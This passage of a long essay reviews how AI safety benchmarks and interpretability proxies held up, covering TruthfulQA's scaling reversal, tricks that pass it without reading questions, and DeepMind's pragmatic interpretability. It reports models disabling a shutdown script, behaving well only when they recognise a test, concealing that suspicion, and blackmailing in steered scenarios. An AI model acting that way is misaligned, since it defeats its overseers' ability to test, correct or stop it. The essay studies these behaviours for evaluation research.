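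The largest GPT-3 probably did not do worst just because the researchers had picked questions it got wrong. Its average truth score was also lower than the smallest model's on the 380 questions they had not tried out (0.28 against 0.38, on a scale from 0 to 1). A separate family of models, which played no part in choosing the questions, showed a similar decline with size. When Lin and colleagues changed a few words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, so the wording alone is unlikely to have confused them.

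### The trend reverses

Lin and colleagues later added results for newer models, including the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Among the largest of these models, truthfulness rose with size instead of falling, but slowly. A straight-line extrapolation gave an instruction-following model with 10²⁰ parameters only 48% on the multiple-choice version. Lin and colleagues correctly expected faster progress than that. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a post from January 2025, reported that the highest scores now often came from the most capable models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance on a new version with two answer options per question.

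Part of the reversal looks like a real improvement. The team found that models trained further after their initial training on text, for example with human feedback, scored substantially higher than models of similar general ability without that further training. Knowledge alone is unlikely to explain this difference. The further training probably made models less inclined to repeat what people commonly say.

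But untreated models also improved with size, which the theory of imitative falsehoods had not predicted, possibly because the web contains corrections as well as misconceptions. TruthfulQA's source for its question about cracking one's knuckles is Wikipedia's list of common misconceptions, which most language models were probably trained on. They may also have been trained on the benchmark itself, because its questions and answers have been public since 2021.

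*Certainty robustness* (2026) still cites TruthfulQA's result on older models as evidence that larger models are sometimes less truthful, more than a year after the benchmark's own team reported that the trend had reversed.

### Passing without reading the question

If TruthfulQA measures truthfulness, a system that can't see the questions should score poorly. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision procedure could in theory get 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions.

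The procedure exploits how the false answers were written. For the question of whether water can be turned into wine, the choices are one "no" and three versions of "yes", two of which mention Jesus or miracles. If either of those two were true, the plain "yes" would also be true. Only one answer can be correct, so both must be wrong. Another trick is to pick the answer least like the others. Turner's working version, which used a language model to apply the tricks, got about two-thirds of the questions right.

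The TruthfulQA team responded with the two-answer version, which pairs each correct answer with one carefully chosen false one. They also checked whether models had been using the tricks. If the extra options had given useful clues, capable models should have scored higher with more of them, but nearly all scored higher with two. This is only weak evidence that models weren't using the tricks, because guessing gets 50% with two answers and about 20% with five, so a model that sometimes used them could still have scored higher on the new version.

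The new version also has flaws. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six features of an answer's wording, such as length, hedging and number of negations. The classifier had no access to the questions or to any facts, but it identified the true answer 68.9% of the time. Most of its success came from negations. According to the paper's project page, 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false answers.

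A test-taker could exploit that difference by picking whichever answer opens with a negation and guessing if both or neither do. If the two answers in a pair were independent, only the true one would open with a negation in 23.5% of pairs (0.25 × 0.94), and only the false one in 4.5% (0.06 × 0.75). Guessing on the remaining 72% would add 36 points, for a total score of about 59.5%.

This doesn't prove that models score well by looking for the word "no". Many questions ask about something false, so the right answer is naturally negative. Namjoo and colleagues also removed the pairs that most revealed the right answer, which left 476 of 790 and reduced their classifier's accuracy to 52.2%, close to guessing. They then ranked 14 openly available models on the full set and the cleaned one. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.915, within the range they got by removing pairs at random. The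 flaw therefore didn't seem to determine which of these models did best, though the largest had only 14 billion parameters.

### Separating safety from general ability

Even a test without such flaws might mostly measure what a model knows. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked this for a wide range of safety benchmarks. The title refers to presenting a gain in general ability as a gain in safety, intentionally or not.

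They first collected results on 12 tests of ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, in a table B with a row for each model and a column for each test. They rescaled each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that tests with widely spread scores would not dominate. Then they calculated the first principal component, which is the set of weights w that makes the weighted totals differ as much as possible between models. (The squares of the weights must add up to 1, or one could increase the differences just by using larger weights.) A model's capability score is its weighted total:

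capability scoreᵢ = Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ wⱼ

With only two tests whose scores tended to rise together, each would get a weight of 0.71, and a model one standard deviation above average on both would score 1.42. With the actual 12 tests, a single score computed this way captured about 71% of the variation among the study's 26 chat models, so treating general ability as one quantity was a reasonable simplification.

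For each safety benchmark, Ren and colleagues then calculated the Spearman correlation, which compares the order of the models by capability with their order by safety score. When there are no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The example below uses the capability scores of five models in the study and invented scores on a safety test.

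| Model | Capability score | Capability rank | Safety score (invented) | Safety rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.58 | 1 | 58 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1.10 | 2 | 61 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.72 | 3 | 47 | 3 | 0 |
| D | −1.86 | 4 | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| E | −7.56 | 5 | 34 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 0.8. If a second test ranked the same models 5, 2, 4, 3 and 1, the sum would be 34 and ρ would be −0.7, meaning more capable models tend to do worse on it.

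Five models are too few for a real study. They can be ranked in 120 orders, and 8 of those give a correlation of 0.8 or more with a ranking by ability, so a test with no connection to ability would score that high about one time in 15. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, nearly drew a false conclusion from too few models. In their first seven, two safety tests for AI agents had a correlation of −0.64, as if being safer by one measure made a model less safe by the other. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02.

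Ren and colleagues reported their correlations as percentages, so 81.2% is the same as 0.812. These are their figures from 2024 for chat models, with every test scored so that higher means safer:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
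| MT-Bench | Conversation, graded to match human preferences | 78.7% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP biology | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −87.5% |

The ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so TruthfulQA correlated more strongly with general ability than two ability tests typically did with each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that TruthfulQA had become little more than a measure of accuracy, and that a developer could score higher just by training a larger model.

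The negative figures are for problems that were getting worse as models improved. ETHICS tests whether a model can tell right from wrong, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure how it behaves. Ren and colleagues mention this difference between knowledge and behaviour as a possible explanation, but warn against relying on it without measuring.

How a benchmark is scored can matter as much as its subject. Suppose two models are perfectly calibrated, but one is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, while the other is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome, and lower is better. It gives the first model 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 and the second 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. The second model looks better calibrated only because it is more accurate. Across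 the chat models, the correlation with accuracy was 95.5% for Brier scores but only 20.1% for a measure that compares confidence directly with the rate of correct answers.

### Does a high correlation count against a test?

The models in such a study come from a particular period, and newer ones tend to be both more capable and more thoroughly trained for safety, so a correlation between capability and safety could reflect the safety training. If developers started removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, the WMDP correlation could turn positive even if the questions stayed the same.

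One of the paper's authors accepted in an online discussion that the correlations depend on which models and ability tests researchers choose, and that they might not last once developers adopt new safety techniques. The author still defended the correlations as a practical first step towards finding out which safety problems will remain as models grow.

The TruthfulQA team made a more specific version of the objection. To score well, a model must know the truth and be disposed to state it. If every developer had trained that disposition into its models equally well, the remaining differences in score would come from knowledge. Scores would then correlate highly with ability because the safety training had worked. The team added that models don't yet seem perfectly disposed to state the truth.

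Both sides have some evidence. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 69.7% even among base models, which had not had safety training, so that training can't explain all of the correlation. But the gap between base models and similarly capable chat models shows that the training had an effect.

TruthfulQA's history is the clearest reason not to treat the correlation as a fixed property of a test. Among the four sizes of GPT-3 in 2021, truthfulness fell with each increase in size, giving a Spearman correlation of −1. Three years later, the correlation was strongly positive on much the same questions. Anyone who had used this measure to choose research problems in 2021 would have correctly ranked truthfulness near the top, because increasing model size alone did not improve it.

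Another objection is that a safety property is still real if it improves with ability. If a more knowledgeable model gives less false medical advice, its users are better off, whatever caused the improvement. Ren and colleagues don't deny this, but they argue that safety researchers should work on problems that persist or grow as models become more capable, because developers will shrink the others anyway by building more capable models.

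That advice is sensible only if the test captures the problem. A high correlation can mean that greater ability is fixing the failure, or that the test is measuring ability and missing the failure. Someone who assumes the first when the second is true will abandon an unsolved problem. The correlation is a good reason to investigate a test, but finding out which explanation is right requires a new test of the same failure.

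### Newer comparisons

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) came closest to repeating the 2024 study, in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to see whether tests meant to measure the same property rank models in the same order. Safety tests often did not. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with ability tests than with other tests of the same property, though the correlations with ability tests were negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The findings were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

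Desai and colleagues classed TruthfulQA as a knowledge test rather than a safety test, grouping it with three question sets that include medical exam questions. They tried to predict which questions each model would get right, first assuming that two benchmarks in the group drew on one shared ability, then allowing a separate ability for each. Allowing separate abilities improved the predictions by an average of only 0.002, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This fits the view that TruthfulQA now mostly measures knowledge, at least in its multiple-choice form.

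By their definition, however, TruthfulQA wasn't saturated. They called a benchmark saturated if the best model led the median model by less than 5% of the possible range of scores, which was true of four other benchmarks. But the models ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters, so this result is weak evidence about the strongest few.

Other recent studies suggest that "safety" covers several quantities, which may not all rise with general ability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that eight safety benchmarks, given to 134 models, measured three separate abilities. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to take dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general capability and safety. It measured capability by models' ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. A year earlier, Ren and colleagues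 had treated ratings from the same platform as an alignment test.

Wang and colleagues found that a benchmark's correlation with general knowledge can depend on how the benchmark is scored. In R-Judge, models label records of an AI agent's actions as safe or unsafe. The main score had a correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge, but the share of safe records correctly labeled safe had a correlation of only 0.16. The main score was also easy to exploit, since a program that always answers "unsafe" would get 0.69, a higher score than five of the 21 models tested.

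### Tests that models recognise

The evidence so far doesn't suggest that models behave differently on TruthfulQA than in ordinary use. A model that can correctly say what happens when someone breaks a mirror has no obvious reason to give ordinary users a false answer. Tests of misaligned behaviour are different, because a model with misaligned goals would have a reason to behave well until nobody was checking. Even a model with no such plan may have learned to behave better in certain artificial situations.

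In 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behaviour in 0% of cases on existing tests. When researchers partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. Without the second measurement, the tests would have looked solved, and a developer might have dropped them or advertised the result.

The true rate in real use could be higher than 8%, because the researchers had suppressed the awareness only partly, or lower, because interfering with a model can also disturb it in other ways. But the change from 0% shows that the original result depended on something other than a reliable tendency to behave well.

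Since then, models have come to recognize evaluations very often. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model may consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it, and even a model that suspects a test may behave as it would have anyway. The figure is still worrying, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it suspects nothing and never when it suspects a test. If it is suspicious in 96% of test cases, the test will show misbehaviour in 0.04 × 10%, or 0.4%, of cases. In ordinary use, where it might rarely be suspicious, the rate would be close to 10%.

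Harder questions, the usual response to a saturated benchmark, may not help with tests of misalignment, because an elaborate trap is often less realistic than a simple one and so may be easier to recognise. Developers also can't rely on a model to say when it suspects a test, since Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. A near-perfect score therefore needs to come with an estimate of how often the model recognised the test, and preferably a measurement of how it behaves when it doesn't.

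### How to retire a test

TruthfulQA is still widely used, though apparently not by the developers of the strongest models. Namjoo and colleagues describe it as the standard truthfulness benchmark and note that popular testing software includes it. But in May 2026 the best score on one public leaderboard was 66.9%, by Granite 3.3 8B Instruct, a small model from IBM. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had come close to human performance on the two-answer version more than a year earlier. The two scores may come from different versions of the test, but leading developers have probably stopped publishing their results on that leaderboard, since a small model is at the top.

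No single benchmark has clearly replaced TruthfulQA, but some researchers have found another use for it. *CHORD* (2026), which presents a method for detecting false answers, uses the benchmark because it lists both correct answers and tempting wrong ones. For that purpose, it matters less whether the best models still fall for the misconceptions.

When a benchmark falls out of use without explanation, outsiders can't tell whether developers solved the problem, found the test faulty or disliked their scores. Researchers retire a benchmark well when they explain why, name a successor and record what they learned. DeepMind did part of this for a research method, sparse autoencoders, when it published its reasons for giving them lower priority.

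The TruthfulQA team explained the flaw in the original multiple-choice format, recommended the two-answer version, and compared models on both. In a discussion of *Gaming TruthfulQA*, one of the benchmark's creators welcomed the idea of better versions, and a commenter asked whether the team would officially endorse one and direct people to it. Such an endorsement is useful because other researchers are unlikely to agree on a successor by themselves.

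However, the two-answer version uses the same questions in a new format. Lin and colleagues had pointed out in 2021 that their benchmark didn't cover specialised subjects, long pieces of writing or long conversations with someone trying to mislead the model. A successor for today's models would need to test those things, since a model that correctly answers the benchmark's questions about mirrors and knuckles can still invent a legal precedent.

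The record of what researchers learned from a test is worth keeping even if nobody runs the test again. For TruthfulQA, it would include the findings that models trained to imitate people can become less truthful as they grow, and that further training improved truthfulness more than size did. It would also include the ways to pass without reading the questions, so that the next team can check for them before publishing.

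By the standard set out earlier, TruthfulQA is a mixed case. It identified a real failure that developers could then train against, but many people kept using its score as a general measure of truthfulness after it had come to depend largely on knowledge. A retired test can still help detect problems. As Lin and colleagues originally advised, a low score is a sign that something is wrong, even though a high score doesn't show that a model is truthful elsewhere.

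## How early the check can be demanded

Researchers competed over reconstruction error for more than a year before several groups tested sparse autoencoders on practical tasks, so an earlier test could have saved a lot of work. But an early test can also lead researchers to abandon a good idea. Christiano's first attempt to train a language model on human preferences, in 2017, did not look promising enough to scale up, and three years later the method worked. Anyone who wants researchers to check a proxy against the original failure therefore has to specify how soon they should do it and what should happen to a project that hasn't passed yet.

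Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave a specific answer in December 2025, after its disappointing experience with autoencoders. Researchers who think science depends on curiosity disagreed with much of it.

### The DeepMind procedure

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* advises researchers to start from a real goal, which it calls a North Star, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they are being tested. Nobody can work on this goal directly because it concerns future models, so researchers choose a proxy task on a current model. Success on that task must be something that would change their minds about the North Star. According to the paper, lower reconstruction error is not a good proxy task because it has no clear goal behind it.

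Researchers then start with the simplest methods, such as rewording the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, fitting a linear probe, or steering (changing the model's activations while it runs to shift its behaviour). They should invent a new method only if these fail, and only after finding out why.

The team's main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's tests until researchers partly suppressed its awareness of being tested. Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describes how simple the method was. The researchers recorded the activations for a prompt like "you're in a test" and for one like "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted the difference:

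x′ = x − c(a_test − a_user)

Here x is the model's activation at some point, and c sets the strength of the change. If the two prompts gave (3, 1) and (1, 1), the difference would be (2, 0), and with c = 1, an activation of (4, 5) would become (2, 5). Sparse autoencoders did not beat this method, although researchers had hoped they would find cleaner directions for such concepts.

The team recommends a time limit for projects that start from curiosity instead of a task. Researchers begin in a setting that is likely to matter, such as worrying behaviour in a deployed model, and follow whatever interests them. Every few days they stop to ask whether they have found anything. After about two weeks, they look for a task that would show their insight is real, preferably with help from someone outside the project. They may invent the task to suit what they found. If they can't think of one, they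 can set one more fixed period, and they should move on if they still have no task when it ends.

In one project the team supervised, two researchers compared a model trained to reason at length with its base model. The models' predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those where the reasoning model wrote "Wait" and backtracked. When the researchers supplied the "Wait", the base model continued fairly well on its own. This suggested that the base model could already backtrack, but didn't do so at the right times. To test this, the researchers let the base model write and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

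### A model that disabled its own shutdown

The team's study of shutdown resistance is an example of what they mean by starting simple. A model solved maths problems in a computer terminal, using a command to fetch each new one. A message warned that fetching the next problem would trigger a shutdown, before the model had finished them all. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after being explicitly asked to allow the shutdown.

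Such behaviour might mean that a model resists human control, or it might have a harmless explanation. The North Star was to tell which, and this case served as the proxy task. Examining the activations of a model as large as Gemini 2.5 Pro takes a lot of resources, so the team first read its written reasoning. Gemini seemed confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and comply with the shutdown. If that was the cause, removing the conflict should end the resistance. The team changed the prompt to say clearly that shutdown took absolute precedence. Gemini then complied every time, and the team investigated no further.

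This is good evidence for methods that take little effort, since the explanation led to a prediction that could have failed. But "confused" may be too kind. A model that cared more about finishing its work than about letting people switch it off, but obeyed direct orders, would also have complied once the order was clear. That tendency would still matter whenever a user forgot to state the priority. Palisade, a research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. The DeepMind team couldn't investigate those models, which are closed to outsiders, but guessed that models specialised for coding may treat a script they can disable as a puzzle.

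Reading a model's reasoning may also become less useful. Lindsey notes that OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A researcher repeating the study on a newer model might need the resource-intensive methods sooner.

### Galileo's telescope

In a comment on the DeepMind post, Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who works on a theory of agency, objected to how the team chooses its projects. He argued that important science often comes from open-ended curiosity, and that people turn away from it when they keep asking what will have the most impact or pay off within ten years. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world before they had invented the theories.

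Ngo also feared that practical goals would gradually become political ones. A project to stop models from behaving differently in tests might end up mainly producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders. He still considered the DeepMind approach more principled than much other safety research.

Rohin Shah, also at DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, so people who think such work can reduce the risk should generally prefer it. Another commenter asked whether curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that created the danger.

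*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) gives an example from outside AI. Around 1600, the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, were doing useful work grinding lenses for spectacles. In 1608, a Dutch spectacle-maker applied for a patent on a spyglass. Galileo built his own the next year and improved its magnification from three-fold to twenty-fold. He showed the Venetian senators ships fifty miles away, and they doubled his salary. Then he pointed the telescope at the sky, for no practical reason, and saw the moons of Jupiter.

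A reader objected that Galileo had not been idly curious. Galileo had long been thinking about the great scientific questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and revised the essay to explain Galileo's interest in whether the Earth orbits the Sun.

With that correction, the story supports the DeepMind team almost as well as it supports Bau. Galileo had an important question and observations that gave him evidence about it, but he could not have foreseen what he would find or what use it would be. Nanda wants research findings to be both true and useful, and asks for an objective task to check that they are true and a North Star to make sure they are useful. Galileo's discovery of moons would have done well on truth and badly on usefulness. Newton and Darwin could not have foreseen the uses of their work either, but both had plenty of evidence to test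 their ideas against. The argument from curiosity is therefore much stronger against demanding early usefulness than against demanding an early test.

The DeepMind team partly accepts this. It says that North Stars matter less to someone who simply wants to understand neural networks, but that such a person still needs objective tests. It also concedes that undirected work may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of that work the field needs. Its argument is about what the next researcher to choose a project should work on. The team expects that there is already too much curiosity-led work, because many researchers enjoy it most.

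That expectation is hard to check. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked on pragmatic interpretability. But we can't tell from a headcount which approach has too many people without some idea of what one more person would achieve in each. The team itself finds it hard to tell whether ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models are overcrowded.

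### Exploring first and testing last

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic is a more awkward counterexample because the DeepMind team admires its results. Lindsey's team, then five people, would take an interesting question and try whatever came to mind until it understood what was going on. Lindsey found objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful along the way, and was wary of focusing on them too much.

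The work on Sonnet 4.5 began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. The steered model blackmailed people more often in the test scenarios. The rate of blackmail would have been a bad target, because researchers trying to raise it could have found a direction that simply made the model behave worse, and learned nothing about its awareness of tests. Stopping the model from mentioning tests was a more sensible target, but it was not enough. Several steering directions achieved it completely without producing any blackmail, so the team had to keep exploring to understand how these differed from the directions that did produce it.

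Another project started from the vague question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot plays. Its researchers spent a month or two without a clear goal before finding that the main way activations varied seemed to correspond to how strongly the model was playing that character. This gave them their first testable questions, such as whether holding this quantity high would make the model harder to jailbreak without making it less capable. The DeepMind team acknowledges that the project might have gone nowhere if it had started with a search for proxy tasks.

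A strict two-week limit with one two-week extension would have stopped the project after four weeks, possibly before it found anything. The DeepMind team replies that Lindsey's researchers had unusual advantages. They were among the first to look inside new frontier models, where there was a lot to discover, and they had very good judgement about which leads to pursue. Most researchers have neither advantage and so need stricter limits.

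This is a reasonable reply, though oddly the team's main example of task-led research began as free exploration. We can also infer little about the average result from the successes, since nobody has listed the explorations that lasted two months and found nothing.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* states the rule more strictly in its main text than in an appendix. The main text advises against extending a project more than once if it still has no proxy task. The appendix describes the limit as a check-in, after which researchers can consciously decide to continue if they see progress or still have ideas. It also allows more time for slow work, such as designing new architectures, and encourages researchers to try a second approach to the same problem after the first fails. The strict version could have ended the Assistant project, but the lenient one would hardly restrain anyone,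 because researchers absorbed in an unproductive project usually still have ideas.

### Gaming the new tasks

Other critics think that Goodhart's law will spoil the new tasks as it spoiled reconstruction error. The DeepMind team itself gives the example of a lie detector that works only when a model writes "I should lie now." Such a detector could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss a model that deceives people strategically.

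The team says researchers should keep attacking their own proxy by asking how it could diverge from the real goal and testing on different data, and should replace the task when it no longer tracks that goal. Critics call this a good habit but not a method, because it doesn't explain how anyone would know that a task had stopped tracking a goal nobody can measure yet. The team has no general answer, but the work on image defences suggests a partial one, which is to have other people attack the link between the task and the goal as well as the score.

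A related worry is that practical tasks will crowd out understanding. Studying a model's internals takes extra effort, and if every such study has to beat a simpler method that ignores them, only the studies that win will continue, regardless of what the others taught. But the team requires that comparison only of people who propose a method, while someone who claims to understand a behaviour just has to make a prediction that could fail, such as which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving people. This largely answers the worry, provided that reviewers and managers respect the distinction.

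Even a fair test on a current model can mislead. One commenter noted that forcing a model to begin its answer with words like "My secret plan is" can be an effective way to extract secrets. More capable models will probably learn to recognise the trick, so a ranking of methods based on today's models could be wrong for later ones. The commenter preferred to train a model to recognise the trick and test the methods on that model. The DeepMind team accepts artificial models for testing one narrow question but trusts real ones more, because an artificial model may have peculiarities that no future system will share.

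### Early verdicts that changed

A strict limit does little harm if early failures are nearly always final. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, gives reasons to doubt that they are. People once mocked neural networks as a dead end. Generating text was a niche topic, and reinforcement learning was deeply unfashionable until 2022. Outside AI, number theory seemed irrelevant until modern encryption. Potts has seen several such changes and so prefers to judge individual claims rather than dismiss whole fields.

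The list shows that reversals happen but not how often, because it leaves out the fields that people dismissed and rightly forgot. Most of its examples also involve a field's reputation rather than a failed test. Number theory, for example, lacked practical uses, but mathematicians could always check its proofs.

Potts also said in August 2025 that he could not point to a clear success for interpretability in AI safety, a verdict that soon needed revising. When GPT-4o became sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as is publicly known, nobody used its activations to find or fix the problem. He expected behavioural tests to start failing eventually and thought interpretability might help then. By December, the DeepMind team could cite Sonnet 4.5, where behavioural tests had failed as he had expected and steering had helped.

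Specific tests of autoencoders have had more mixed results. *Methodological disaster zone*, a page of annotated joke lyrics about interpretability, mentions *AxBench*, a paper whose title says that even simple baselines outperform autoencoders at steering. A later paper replied in its title that autoencoders "can outperform simple baselines". Nanda's team also cites work by Nguyen and colleagues in which autoencoders seemed better at detecting personal information, though not when all the data was in English. These exceptions suggest that an early negative result may apply only to one way of using a method, but they don't restore the broad hopes of 2023.

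Sometimes an early test fails because the models aren't ready. Researchers had predicted for years that models would behave differently when tested, but before 2025 they had seen little more than a model remarking that a question looked like a test. Anyone studying the problem in 2023 would have had almost nothing to work with. The DeepMind team usually advises waiting in such cases. Preference learning for language models also became convincing after the models had improved. In both cases, researchers could have stopped early and lost little as long as somebody returned to the idea later, so a time limit does most harm when people treat it as final.

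### What the disagreement depends on

Part of the dispute is about a fact that nobody has measured, which is how well two weeks of work predicts the eventual result. Suppose that one new idea in ten is good, and that 60% of good ideas and 10% of bad ones show some promise within two weeks. If an idea shows none, the probability that it is good is

(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.047

A fresh idea has a 10% chance of succeeding, so switching is about twice as good a bet. But if only 10% of good ideas show promise that early, the same calculation gives a project that fails the check a 10% chance too, so the check provides no information and researchers might as well drop projects at random. Shah and Ngo could settle some of their disagreement with such figures. A large laboratory could estimate them by letting a few randomly chosen projects run past the limit and counting how many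 succeed.

Two people could agree on how often early failures reverse and still choose different projects, because even better figures on reversals would not settle how much time is left. Suppose a fundamental project has a 10% chance of producing something worth 20 units but needs eight years, while a practical project reliably produces 1 unit within a year. With plenty of time, the fundamental project is the better choice because it is worth 2 units on average. If there is only a 30% chance that results will still matter in eight years, its average value falls to 0.6 units, and the practical project is the better choice.

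Nanda's team particularly values work that would be useful within two to five years, because it takes seriously the chance that advanced AI will arrive by then. But it would want quick feedback even if advanced AI were 20 years away, because it believes that long-term progress generally happens in shorter steps. Ngo's examples cast doubt on that belief, and the disagreement would remain even if there were more time.

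Time pressure also helps explain why Lindsey's team turned towards quicker results in 2026. Several of the team's stated reasons are immediate needs, such as finding out why a model misbehaved. The team still continued some basic research on how models think and generalise.

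## The cases side by side: which signs went with which outcomes

Two of the eight cases were fruitful, six were mixed, and none simply drifted. Comparing them also requires judging which way each mixed case leans. Each entry in the table is followed by the first year in which an outsider could have learned that answer from published work. If something never happened, the year given is when researchers moved on, because until then somebody might still have done it. Each outcome is followed by the year when both its good and bad sides were visible. "Untested" means the opportunity never arose or nobody took it.

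| Case | Checked against the original failure | Held through scale-up | Adversarial follow-up | Return to the failure at saturation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human preferences | Yes (2017) | Yes (2020) | Yes (2022) | Yes (2020) | Fruitful (2022) |
| Probes for what a model holds true | Mixed (2022) | Untested | Yes (2023) | Untested | Fruitful (2023) |
| Sparse autoencoders | Mixed (2025) | Yes (2024) | Yes (2025) | Untested | Mixed, nearer fruitful (2025) |
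| Truthfulness question sets | Mixed (2021) | No (2024) | Yes (2024) | Mixed (2025) | Mixed, nearer fruitful (2025) |
| Weak-to-strong training | Untested | Mixed (2026) | Mixed (2025) | Yes (2026) | Mixed, nearer drifted (2026) |
| Robustness to small image changes | Mixed (2018) | Mixed (2026) | Yes (2017) | Untested | Mixed, nearer drifted (2026) |
| Machine unlearning | Mixed (2024) | Untested | Yes (2024) | Mixed (2025) | Mixed, nearer drifted (2025) |
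| Side-effect penalties | No (2022) | Untested | No (2022) | Mixed (2019) | Mixed, nearer drifted (2022) |

Someone else could reasonably have filled in these entries differently:

- Preference learning, scale-up: people went on approving of what larger models produced, although their approval became a weaker sign of good work.
- Preference learning, saturation: a reward has no maximum, but in 2020 researchers deliberately pushed one past the point where it meant anything and asked people to judge the results.
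- Truth probes, original failure: Burns's team tried prompts full of wrong answers, but no model that lied.
- Truth probes, scale-up: the proof against the method applies to models of any size, so a larger test could not have rescued it.
- Sparse autoencoders, original failure: the practical tests came only after more than a year of competition over reconstruction.
- Sparse autoencoders, outcome: they lean towards fruitful because Anthropic still called them a valuable tool in June 2026.
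- Truthfulness question sets, original failure: the questions are themselves samples of the failure, but only of its short and general forms.
- Weak-to-strong training, scale-up: strong models beat weak supervisors across a wide range of sizes in 2023, but a method that did well on small models gained nothing measurable on a production model in 2026.
- Weak-to-strong training, adversarial follow-up: theorists derived limits and Anthropic reported its own null result, but neither group set out to refute the idea.
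- Image robustness, original failure: Gilmer's group made the check in 2018, and most of the field carried on as before.
- Image robustness, scale-up: the attacks carried over to commercial assistants, while the evidence for the defences comes mostly from small photographs.
- Image robustness, outcome: this work taught researchers as much as truth probes did, but they went on raising the score for years after the link was in doubt.
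- Unlearning, scale-up: the test on a very large model, Moonshot's, used filtered training data instead of unlearning.
- Unlearning, saturation: one team built stricter tests, while others kept reporting the old score.
- Side-effect penalties, saturation: SafeLife was much harder than the gridworlds, but it was still a game.

### The signs in turn

A sign looks necessary for a fruitful outcome if every fruitful case has it, and sufficient if no drifted case has it. Counting each mixed case under the outcome it leans toward gives four fruitful cases and four drifted ones.

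Only two cases show clearly whether researchers checked their work against the original failure. They checked preference learning from the start, and it was fruitful, while they never checked side-effect penalties outside games, and that work leans towards drifted. Both cases fit the idea that checking helps, but the other entries are mixed or untested, so we can't tell from the table whether a check is necessary or sufficient for fruitful work.

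The mixed entries differ in what researchers did after a check. When checks on truth probes and autoencoders went badly, leading researchers turned to other methods or other tests. After the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, and again after the recovery of unlearned knowledge in 2024, many people kept improving the same score. So acting on the result of a check may matter more than running one. This pattern fits the outcomes well, but it was found only after the outcomes were known, and it comes close to restating the definition of drifting.

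The two reformulations that clearly held up in large models, preference learning and sparse autoencoders, were both fruitful. This suggests that holding up at scale is sufficient for a reformulation to be fruitful, though two cases are very few, and the "yes" for autoencoders means only that they didn't break on larger models. Holding up at scale isn't necessary. TruthfulQA was fruitful even though its best-known result, that larger models are less truthful, reversed as models improved, and truth probes taught researchers something without any large-scale test.

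Adversarial follow-up shows the clearest pattern in the table. All four cases on the fruitful side had it, and the two cases without a clear "yes" are on the other side, so it looks necessary for a fruitful outcome. It clearly isn't sufficient, because image robustness and unlearning also attracted serious attacks and are still on the other side.

Saturation is the least informative of the four signs, because three of the proxies never got near their limit. Preference learning and weak-to-strong training are the two clear "yes" entries for going back to the original failure, but they had opposite outcomes, so going back isn't sufficient for a fruitful result. No case has a clear "no", so whether it is necessary remains open.

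Weak-to-strong training also shows how good research can make an outcome look worse. After reaching a score of 0.97 on small models, the researchers met the sign by trying a related method on a production model. The null result from that test is the main reason the case leans towards drifted, and without the test it would look like a success.

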